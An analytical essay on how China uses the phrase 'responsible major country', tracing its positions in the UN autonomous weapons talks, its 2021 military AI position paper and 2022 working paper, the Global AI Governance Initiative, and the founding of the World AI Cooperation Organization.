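# China as a “responsible major country” in military AI and AI governance

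## What “responsible major country” means and how China came to use it

“Responsible major country” is the usual official English for 负责任大国 (*fuzeren daguo*), which Chinese leaders and diplomats use to describe China as a powerful state that meets its international duties. They adopted the phrase in the 1990s and have since applied it to matters as different as peacekeeping and tariffs, and later to artificial intelligence. China submitted a position paper on military AI to a disarmament meeting in Geneva in December 2021, and President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Officials and scholars have argued for some twenty-five years about what the phrase means, and whether China's conduct in AI fits it depends on the meaning chosen.

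### The words

*Daguo* literally means “big country”, and translators have never settled on one English version. Nordin and Smith, in *China’s Rise and “Responsibility” in the 21st Century*, list “responsible power”, “responsible great power” and “responsible major country”. The official weekly Beijing Review (2007) used “responsible big nation”. The choice matters a little because “great power” has a technical meaning in the study of international relations. Hedley Bull, whose theory is the starting point for much of this literature, held that great powers have special rights and duties that other states recognize. A state's hold on the status therefore depends on whether others accept the way it uses its power, as Loke explains in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*.

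"Major country" is milder, and it fits the official position that China does not seek to rank above other countries. In March 2017 a reporter asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi whether China was trying to displace the United States as global leader. Wang replied that people should talk about responsibility rather than leadership, because China believes all countries are equal, large or small (Xinhua, 2017). But at the same press conference he also spoke of China's obligations as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, a status that only four other countries hold.

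Some Chinese appeals to responsibility do not use the phrase, and some are not about China. Decoding China's *Responsible*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, quotes Wang using the phrase in January 2024 to describe China's support for developing countries. The same entry quotes Xi saying in April 2021 that big countries should behave in a way that befits their status and with a greater sense of responsibility, which is a demand on others as much as a promise. Xi's remark at Davos in 2017 that keeping to the Paris climate agreement is a responsibility to future generations applies to every signatory. Counting all of these as China's description of itself overstates how much China has promised about its own behavior.

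The Chinese word for responsibility, *zeren*, has the same two meanings as the English word. Chen Zhimin, in *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy*, separates a forward-facing sense, the obligations a state should fulfill, from a rear-facing sense, its accountability for what it did or failed to do. Nordin and Smith find related ideas in the characters. *Ze* has associations with money, debt and duty, while *ren* depicts a person with a loaded carrying pole and means to serve in a position. A government can set its own duties and announce that it has fulfilled them, but accountability requires someone else with the right to question the government and judge its answer inadequate.

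Zhang and Austin (2001), in *Power and Responsibility in Chinese Foreign Policy*, point out that international law explicitly defines the responsibility of states, for instance toward foreigners and their property. The responsibility of great powers, however, is political and moral. It depends on what those powers and the rest of international society expect, so no legal text can settle disagreements about it.

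### Four kinds of responsibility

Chen sorts China's responsibilities by four positions it holds. As a large developing state, China is responsible for improving its own people's lives. Chen treats success at this as a contribution to the whole world, because China had a fifth of the world's population, and cites the fall in rural poverty from 250 million people in 1978 to about 23 million in 2005. As a sovereign state, China must keep its treaties, which included 267 multilateral ones by the end of 2004. As a great power, it must consider how its policies affect other countries, including effects it did not intend. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it has special duties for peace and security, because the Council acts on behalf of all UN members under Article 24 of the UN Charter.

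Chen acknowledges that these obligations can conflict. In 1973 China spent 6.9% of its state budget on foreign aid while its own population was very poor. In 1997 and 1999 it vetoed UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia because both countries had ties with Taiwan, putting what Beijing considers a core interest ahead of its duty as a permanent member of the Security Council. Chen argues that states mostly take on responsibilities that serve interests they share with others, and may back away when their own core interests are at stake. But a government with four sets of duties can nearly always point to one that it is fulfilling. For example, Deng Xiaoping saw developing China itself as the country's responsibility to the world, which requires little of its foreign policy beyond maintaining a peaceful international environment.

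### From the financial crisis to Xi Jinping

Under Mao Zedong, China backed armed struggles abroad and dismissed arms control treaties as instruments of hegemony. In *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State*, Rosemary Foot (2018) contrasts this with the decades after 1978, when China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and many other agreements, and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Foot cites research from the 1990s by Alastair Iain Johnston and Paul Evans, who drew on interviews with specialists and on documents for internal circulation in China. They found that Chinese elites felt obliged to join the arms control treaty process because they believed that history was moving that way, that a “responsible major power” ought to take part, and that membership would help China's image. The last reason mattered more after the crackdown of June 1989.

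The standard example of the idea is China's response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Currencies across East Asia were collapsing, and a cheaper Chinese currency would have made China's exports more competitive at its neighbors' expense. China chose not to devalue, and lent money to countries in trouble. Chen dates China's embrace of the concept of a “responsible state” to this crisis. Zhang and Austin, however, weigh China's conduct in the crisis against its 1996 missile exercise in the Taiwan Strait, and call the evidence inconclusive and contradictory.

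In 2001 the Chinese scholar Xia Liping published “China: a responsible great power”, which listed criteria for the role. Nordin and Smith place Xia among writers who derive a state's duties from its position in the international system, so that a state's main task is to work out what its rank requires. Bates Gill's reply, *Discussion of 'China: a responsible great power'* (2001), was skeptical. Gill thought that the more China presented its foreign policy as a set of ideals, the more outsiders would suspect it of hiding its intentions. Gill also objected that Xia seemed to make China's future depend on how others treated it, which left the outside world to prevent Chinese irresponsibility, and that some of Xia's views called into question arrangements that other countries regard as vital to their security, such as alliances. That last objection already contains the later quarrel, in which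 China and the United States could each call the other irresponsible without being inconsistent.

The US version dates from September 21, 2005, when Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, gave the speech *Whither China* in New York. Zoellick (2005) argued that the policy of bringing China into the international system had succeeded and now had to go further: “We need to urge China to become a responsible stakeholder in that system.” In his view, a responsible stakeholder recognizes that the system sustains its prosperity and so works to sustain the system. He said China should explain its military spending and doctrine openly, stop the theft of intellectual property, help with the North Korean and Iranian nuclear problems, and “take more than oil from Sudan”. He also said it needed a peaceful political transition at home.

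“Responsible stakeholder” differs from *fuzeren daguo* in both wording and substance. Chinese interpreters struggled to translate “stakeholder”, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations recalls in *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*. Zoellick measured responsibility by support for the existing U.S.-led order. The Chinese reception was wary. Jiang (2007), writing from a Chinese think tank in *Responsibilities of a Big Power*, warned that excessive responsibilities would put the country's development at risk. Foot notes that others saw a plan to contain and overstretch China. According to Beverley Loke's *China’s Great Power Responsibilities and the Politics of Hegemonic (Re)Ordering*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, a consensus emerged that China should be a responsible stakeholder on its own terms.

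Xi, who became party leader in late 2012, had more means to act on that consensus. China set up new institutions, including the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and approved a combat role for its UN peacekeepers. Between September 2021 and March 2023, Xi proposed a Global Development Initiative, a Global Security Initiative and a Global Civilization Initiative, which Loke reads as Chinese alternatives to American ideas of order. Loke also sees a stark gap between this language and China's economic coercion and military conduct toward Taiwan and in the South China Sea. The phrase has meanwhile come to be applied very broadly. Decoding China records that in April 2025 China's economic planning agency cited the country's standing as a “responsible major power” to justify countermeasures against US trade policy.

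### Three explanations and a complication

Much of the scholarship on China's reform era explained its conduct as socialization, in which China entered international institutions, felt pressure to behave as other members did, and gradually adopted their norms. Peacekeeping is probably the best evidence for this explanation. Chen writes that for almost a decade after taking its UN seat in 1971, China stayed out of nearly all votes on peacekeeping operations and paid nothing toward them. By November 2006 it had 1,665 personnel in 11 of the UN's 18 operations, more than any other permanent member of the Security Council.

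A more strategic motive would produce much of the same behavior. *Strategy, identity construction, & China's quest for influence* examines how Chinese officials used the idea of responsibility in three periods between the mid-1990s and 2012, and concludes that they were deliberately rebuilding the country's international identity to weaken foreign opposition to China. But a sincere official and a strategic one could give the same speech. Johnston and Evans had better evidence of motive because they used documents for internal circulation, which weren't written to impress foreigners. They found concern both for the role China ought to play and for the image it would gain. The Taiwan-related vetoes suggest that socialization stopped short of core interests. The vetoes are also unlikely to have helped China's image, so they count against image-building as the only motive.

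In both accounts, the standard for responsible behavior comes from outside China. Foot argues that China under Xi has become more willing to decide for itself what responsible behavior is, because its leaders believe that the West is declining, that their own model is succeeding, and that they have less need to polish their image to suit others. Foot points to the Human Rights Council, where China argues that development should come first and has moved away from the universality of human rights, which it accepted at a conference in Vienna in 1993.

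But the change began before Xi. Nordin and Smith quote the Beijing analyst Yuan Peng saying in 2010 that China did not base its notion of responsibility on American expectations. China also still seems to care what other countries think. Foot expects it to be frustrated because others will grant it the status of responsible great power only selectively, which would hardly trouble a government indifferent to their opinion. Loke adds that Chinese talk of development and solidarity has an audience in parts of the Global South. The evidence suggests that China still wants recognition, seeks more of it from developing countries, and feels freer than before to dispute with Western governments what counts as responsible.

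Nordin and Smith argue that people who want China to uphold the existing order and Chinese thinkers who want to replace it both take responsibility to mean knowing the rules and following them. They disagree about whose rules. Zoellick meant those of the past century, while Yan Xuetong, who writes of “humane authority”, and Zhao Tingyang, who has revived the ancient concept of *tianxia* (“all under heaven”), have in mind norms that Chinese elites would define. Nordin and Smith prefer the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that responsibility begins where rules no longer settle what to do, since helping some people always means neglecting others. That idea is little use to anyone who has to judge a particular vote. Their account of what the two sides share is more useful, and it closely fits the dispute over Syria.

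### Syria and “responsible protection”

At a UN summit in 2005, governments endorsed the responsibility to protect, or R2P. Under R2P, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If it manifestly fails, others may act through the Security Council, by force if necessary. China criticized the idea at first. According to USIP, a US research institute, China then narrowed the principle during the drafting and endorsed the result. In 2011, China did not veto the resolution that authorized force to protect civilians in Libya. Gulf News' *Protecting civilians responsibly* recounts the backlash after Britain, France and the United States appeared to use a limited mandate to pursue regime change.

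China then joined Russia in vetoing resolutions on Syria, six times by November 2017 according to Foot. In 2012 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, said the two countries would be “held responsible” for the situation, using the word in its backward-looking sense. China's assistant foreign minister, Le Yucheng, answered using the other sense. Nordin and Smith quote him as saying, “Being responsible means keeping to principles and saying ‘no’ to what is wrong.” Le added that the world needed “responsible protection” as well as the responsibility to protect.

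That counter-concept came from Ruan Zongze, vice-president of the foreign ministry's think tank, in China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012). Ruan favored diplomacy over military means. He argued that any intervention should aim to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, never to overthrow a government. Those who intervene should support reconstruction afterwards, and the UN should monitor and evaluate them and hold them to account. This argument is cleverer than a plain defense of sovereignty because it takes the standard Western governments were using to criticize China, responsibility as accountability, and applies it to the states that had bombed Libya.

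Sustainable Security's *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (2016) notes that China never adopted “responsible protection” as formal policy. China did not obstruct every measure on Syria, however. Stuenkel (2015), in *Responsible Protection*, recalls that it voted for UN observers, the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons and humanitarian access. Gegout and Suzuki (2020), in *China, Responsibility to Protect, and the Case of Syria*, call its attitude ambiguous and contradictory, but see a country starting to shape norms as well as follow them. *China and the responsibility to protect* attributes Beijing's continuing efforts to limit R2P to fear for the security of its own regime, and its engagement with R2P to its wish for the status of a responsible power.

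China thus called itself responsible both when it endorsed R2P and when it blocked action on Syria. No institution could take the label away, but persuading others that it fit was harder. Foot observes that few elected members of the Security Council voted with China on Syria, and votes in the General Assembly went overwhelmingly against the positions China shared with Russia.

### How the forums decide

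In those two bodies, and a third in Geneva, other states respond to China's claims about AI with votes and objections. In the General Assembly, every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. Resolutions pass by simple majority, or by two thirds on important questions, but they are recommendations and generally do not bind governments. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all UN members. A substantive resolution there needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The Geneva body is the meeting of states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols, each binding only on the states that join it. CCW members also discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, broadly weapons that select and attack targets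 without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal before it reaches a recorded vote.

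## The autonomous weapons talks and the 2021 position paper, 2016 to 2022

In December 2016 China told the members of the CCW that it supported a “legally binding protocol” on how states use lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), with the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as the model. The *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) accepted that the existing law of war applies to LAWS in principle, but argued that it fits them badly. China doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and thought it incapable of judging whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. It also thought it would be hard to say who was accountable for the weapon's use. States review the legality of their own new weapons, but China noted that these reviews differ from country to country and have no binding force.

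That 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't ban developing or building them. China also wanted to define LAWS before discussing anything else. Its diplomats wrote that the human role in particular needed a strict definition, and that phrases like “meaningful human control”, which campaigners for a ban preferred, were too vague to serve as one.

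### A ban on use

From 2017 the discussion took place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every interested state. In April 2018 China circulated a paper there that described LAWS by five traits. Kania (2018) noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the new paper no longer supported a protocol. But a few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced its “desire to negotiate and conclude” a protocol “to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems”.

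The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of nongovernmental groups, added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then included 26 countries. The campaign had asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, and reported that it was "limited to use only". Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, wrote in *Report on Activities* that China did not want to ban development or production.

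A state could keep to such a ban and still design, build and stockpile the weapons, so that it had them ready if it decided to leave the treaty. On the day of the announcement, Kania notes, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, and the proposed ban would not have stopped it. But bans on use alone have a respectable precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war decades before a treaty prohibited making them. China also asked for more than the other four permanent members of the Security Council (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Israel, which all rejected any new law at the same meeting.

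China's conduct in the negotiations was harder to interpret. Time reported that Russian diplomats spent the first morning of the August 2019 talks quibbling over the wording of a draft. Laura Nolan of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who attended, had the impression that the Chinese were happy to let Russia do the obstructing. Time also reported that Chinese delegates had intervened to weaken the text. Two months later, China told the UN General Assembly's debate on conventional arms that a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons was necessary “to prevent automated killing by machines”. *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020) discusses this statement alongside China's own research on such weapons.

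### Eight requests

On December 13, 2021, Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Li called it China's first proposal to regulate the military applications of AI and the first of its kind in the CCW, according to Xinhua (2021). Its subject was broader than that of the earlier papers, since armies also use AI for intelligence, planning and much else besides choosing targets. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the requests come under eight headings:

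| Heading | Who should act | What China asks |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Countries, “especially major countries” | Develop and use military AI in a prudent and responsible manner; do not seek “absolute military advantage”; avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance |
| Military policies | Countries | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, or use an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security |
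| Law and ethics | Countries | Make new weapons comply with international humanitarian law; observe national or regional ethical norms; reduce collateral casualties; prevent misuse and indiscriminate effects |
| Technological security | Countries | Make AI more secure, reliable and manageable; keep “relevant weapon systems” under human control and try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; restrict the military use of AI data |
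| Research and development | Countries | Exercise self-restraint; involve people throughout a weapon's life cycle; hold humans finally responsible; train operators |
| Risk management and control | Countries | Regulate military AI by tiers and categories; avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences; limit proliferation |
| Rules-making | Countries | Talk to one another and to companies, researchers and international organizations; work toward a universal regime based on broad consensus |
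| International cooperation | Developed countries, then everyone | Developed countries should help developing ones govern AI; all should oppose ideological dividing lines and overstretched claims of national security, and remove barriers to technology |

China does not call itself a responsible major country anywhere in the 2021 position paper. It appears by name only where it welcomes others' efforts and makes its requests, and it accepts no duty that it does not also ask of every other state. The word “responsible” occurs once, in the request about how countries, “especially major countries”, should develop and apply military AI.

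The request applies to China too, since it is a major country. But the country that is ahead would lose the most by giving up “absolute military advantage”, and Kania's 2020 study describes a Chinese military worried about falling behind the United States. The last heading is probably also aimed at the United States, since Washington was restricting China's access to advanced technology on national security grounds. Under that heading, the duty to help falls on developed countries, and China does not count itself among them.

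Some of the requests are also easy to meet. Under the second heading, China assumes that countries will keep developing advanced weapons and objects only to their use for aggression or hegemony, which no government admits to. Under the third, it asks states to observe national or regional ethical norms, which each government or region can write for itself.

The fourth heading has more substance. Under it, China writes that “relevant” weapons “must be under human control”, which is stronger language than it uses almost anywhere else in the paper. But it does not say which weapons are relevant or what counts as control, although it had complained about this kind of vagueness five years earlier. Control could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person watching a screen has a few seconds to press an abort button.

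The paper also contains no ban. It does not mention LAWS by name or refer to the protocol that China had supported in 2016. It has no provision for verification, such as inspections or reports, so states would have no agreed way to find out if another state broke its word. The paper discloses nothing about China's own military AI, including its weapons, its testing rules, and how its commanders keep control. A state could endorse all eight headings without changing any of its programs.

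### Where the praise came from

Chinese officials presented the paper abroad as an appeal to every country. At a press briefing the next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said China was promoting “smart for good” and wanted all countries to agree on norms, according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military*. In the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li asks countries, “especially great powers”, to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. Li uses “great powers” to make a demand of other countries, as the official English text does with “major countries”.

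State media described China as meeting this demand. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), a commentary from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, concluded that the proposals demonstrated “China's sense of responsibility as a major country”. It also accused the United States of treating military AI as a tool of hegemony and of gathering its allies into a “discriminatory clique”. The commentary added that the United States claimed to use military technology responsibly but often killed civilians in drone attacks.

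The commentary also went further than the original paper by saying that countries should avoid “the weaponizing of AI”. China had not asked for this in Geneva, where its paper noted widespread concern about weaponization and then discussed how to regulate the weapons. Readers of China Daily could easily have concluded that China had proposed keeping AI out of weapons altogether.

### Which weapons China would ban

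China returned to definitions in July 2022. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), prepared for the expert group, it proposed to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, almost the same as the traits by which China had described LAWS in 2018:

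1. Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

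China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons that have every one of these characteristics. The paragraph after the list suggests a legal instrument to prohibit systems “with all of the five characteristics”, again following the example of the blinding laser protocol. China introduces the list with “include but not limited to”, which leaves room for additions. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also reads the criteria as cumulative, and finds that China kept to them in the expert group through 2025.

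A small drone with a warhead might circle over a battlefield, pick out a vehicle by its shape and dive on it without anyone approving the target, though an operator could call it back until the moment it struck. The drone is lethal, but it is debatable whether it is autonomous in China's sense, because the operator chose its area and keeps some control. It does not meet the third test, because the operator can stop it, so it falls outside the ban. China would class it as acceptable, provided that it remained under human control throughout, could be suspended at any time and complied with the law of war. The US Defense Department would call the same drone an autonomous weapon, because its directive, which Kania quotes, covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

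If the drone had no radio link, nobody could recall it after launch. It would then be lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop, but China's ban still would not cover it, because it attacks only vehicles of a certain shape and does not learn in flight. It also would not meet the working paper's description of an acceptable weapon, because nobody could suspend it. Yet this drone is a more plausible weapon than anything the ban would cover. Kania, writing about the 2018 version of the list, observed that no military seemed interested in a weapon its operators could never stop, and that a weapon with indiscriminate effects would violate the existing law of war anyway.

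The working paper went further than the 2018 statement in one respect, because China now wrote of prohibiting the weapons themselves, not only their use. It did not expressly say that the ban would cover development and production. Each country would decide its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its national situation. China warned that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defense and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

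### Status, secrecy and competing interests

Two weeks after China released the 2021 position paper, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called it “gibberish” that restricted no machine capable of choosing and firing on targets. The article is right that the paper contains no ban, but it ignores the sentence on human control, which would be hard to reconcile with any weapon that humans cannot recall. The article also claimed that neither China nor the United States had any rules on such weapons, but the Pentagon's directive regulates their development and use. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent.

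China's defenders can reply that everyone was vague. In its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States preferred identifying characteristics of LAWS to negotiating a definition. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that delegations were still discussing whether a weapon with a manual override fell under the group's mandate. Their terms for the human role ranged from “supervision” to “judgment”, each of which could be “meaningful”, “appropriate” or “sufficient”. China had also endorsed legal limits several times by 2022. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares three of the largest developers and describes China's support for a ban as “qualified”, while Russia adamantly opposed any binding instrument and the United States stressed the humanitarian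 benefits of autonomy. These points are a fair defense of China's papers up to 2021, but a weaker defense of its 2022 working paper, which was specific and excluded nearly every weapon that anyone was likely to build.

Megha Pardhi, an analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, read the 2021 paper as a bid for status. Writing in Asia Times, she argued that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international player and to shape norms early, and pointed to stock terms such as “ethics” and “multilateralism”. She also thought China probably feared it could not catch up with others or lacked confidence in its own capabilities. The status motive is easy to believe, given how state media presented the paper. The evidence for the second motive is weaker, because Pardhi infers it from the fact that China proposed rules at all. She considers it unlikely that the Chinese military had instead already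 reached the level it wanted. Her doubts about enforcement are better grounded, because the same software can serve civilian and military purposes, and rules that depend on separating the two may be meaningless.

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disclosed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (May 2022) that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of AI. Both times the Chinese side refused to put the subject on the agenda. In Allen's view, China was improving its reputation by calling for dialogue while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part. He cites the party-owned Global Times, which praised the Geneva proposal in a headline as “showing global responsibility”.

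This account comes from one participant and includes no dates or Chinese explanation, and an army may refuse a bilateral meeting for reasons that have little to do with the topic. But it does bear on how much Chinese diplomats can promise in the position paper. As Allen explains, the armed forces belong to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry has limited authority to speak for them. Its diplomats could be entirely sincere in Geneva and still be unable to commit the people who buy and operate the weapons. Xi leads both the party and the state, though, so he could hold the military to the diplomats' commitments if he chose.

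Kania suspects that the ambiguity is deliberate. She connects it to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's practice of using law to constrain and delegitimize an opponent while keeping its own freedom of action. But she doubts that the military would use fully autonomous lethal weapons in battle, because it has a culture of centralized command and distrusts even human subordinates who act on their own. If she is right, China's insistence on human control is probably sincere and requires it to give up very little.

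In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) attribute China's position to competing practices among people working in the economy, science and technology, defense and diplomacy, rather than to a single strategy. They argue that these practices produce different ideas of how much control humans should keep and pull China's position in different directions. On this account, China can support a ban and define the banned weapons narrowly without anyone having planned the combination. Some of Kania's evidence fits this account. In the 2018 paper, China insisted that nothing agreed in Geneva should impede the development of AI technology, which is an economic concern as much as a military one. Since 2011, the Chinese military's dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys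 targets, which covers far more weapons than the diplomats' five characteristics do.

In passages reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Qiao-Franco and Bode write that the definition sets an “extremely high threshold” for regulation, but that the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think it narrow. The delegates expected rapid advances to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in countries like the United States. That would be a good reason to ban such weapons, but it does not explain why the ban should apply only to those that also kill indiscriminately and learn in ways nobody expected.

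## The Global AI Governance Initiative and China's UN diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. His audience came largely from developing countries. The Initiative deals mainly with civilian AI, whereas China's earlier papers in Geneva had dealt with weapons.

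The day before Xi announced the Initiative, the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Initiative would have taken longer than a day to prepare, but it could have been a response to the first of these controls, imposed a year earlier. Two weeks after the announcement, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, with China as a guest. Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (“The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance”), describes Xi's announcement as a way to put his earlier initiatives on development, security and civilization into practice. Zhang says that Western countries write most of the rules for AI while developing countries have little say, and that the United States uses technological monopolies, blockades and sanctions against China.

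### What China proposed

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on governments to “put equal emphasis on development and security”. China says that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have a greater voice in governing it and receive help to catch up. It opposes “exclusive groups” that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers created through “technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures”. The text does not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target.

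China's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, but does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI “always remains under human control” and that people can review, monitor and trace it.

The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The ministry's Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, a clause missing from the English version. Under that clause, a Chinese company selling a chatbot in Brazil would be subject to Brazilian courts. The same principle protects Chinese censorship, because a foreign company selling a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese limits on political speech.

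Elsewhere, the Chinese text is narrower than the English because it opposes only *maliciously* obstructing other countries' AI, and the English omits the adverb. A government that restricts exports on security grounds can always deny malice, and China may want to use that defense itself one day.

China also supports “discussions within the United Nations framework” on creating an international institution to govern AI, but this does not commit it to giving such an institution any particular power.

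The Global AI Governance Initiative covers military AI in one sentence: “All countries, especially major countries, should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude” to researching, developing and applying it. China made nearly the same request in its 2021 position paper, but there it asked for responsible development and use, not only a responsible attitude. The Initiative omits the paper's warning against seeking “absolute military advantage” and its practical requests about weapons and their operators. China does not call itself a responsible major country in either document.

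### From principles to an organization in Shanghai

On July 1, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It encourages countries to help developing countries gain the skills, infrastructure and technology they need, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That last request suits China's campaign against export controls, but because the resolution is only a recommendation, the United States could support it without lifting any of them.

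A year later, on July 26, 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a longer program, which Xinhua published in full as the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its first five points, in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, cover opportunities, innovation, industrial uses, digital infrastructure and open source. China proposes common standards for computing power and support for Global South countries that want AI suited to their own conditions. It also wants cross-border open-source communities, but it promises free movement only for “non-sensitive technical resources”, and each government can decide what is sensitive.

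On the same day, according to CGTN, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. More countries signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The list does not include India or any major Western democracy.

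China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (decision published by Beijing Daily, 2026). The blogger Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then spoke of 38 founding members and presented China as taking the lead in ratification. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

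Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, analyzes the agreement article by article. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build capacity, coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, cooperate with other organizations, and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a company, license a model or punish a member. Magliveras nevertheless thinks that if WAICO one day produced binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them.

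The members meet in a Council, which decides by consensus. If consensus fails, the Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. China has no veto under these rules, although it has one in the UN Security Council.

The agreement does not set the size of the budget. The Council will set annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take account of what each country can afford. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. Its independence from China will depend largely on who funds it and whose engineers and equipment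 it uses.

### Responsibility as sharing

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi calling WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xi also called it China's answer to the Global South's call. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used similar language at the Security Council on September 23, 2026. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports him saying that AI belongs to all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He asked countries to encourage open source, give developing countries more say, and support the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI.

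Fu said more about military AI that day than China had in the 2023 Initiative. He asked all countries to avoid arms races and strategic miscalculation, to oppose the use of AI weapons against civilians, and to ensure that humans always make the final decision. In Xinhua's report, he calls China an active contributor to AI governance but does not call it a "responsible major country".

Fu used the phrase again two months later, on November 24, when the Security Council debated conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he described China as “a responsible major country”. His evidence was that China had turned technological progress into benefits for people's livelihoods and shared development opportunities with the world. This is close to Deng Xiaoping's view that China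 serves the world by developing itself. It is also an odd argument for a debate about war and peace, since Fu could have pointed to something China had agreed not to build or do.

State media also link responsibility with strength. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a Global Times feature, Chen and Gu (2026) write that China is “shouldering the responsibilities of a major country”. They start with Chinese industry, citing more than 600 million users of generative AI, the world's largest holding of AI patents, and Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download.

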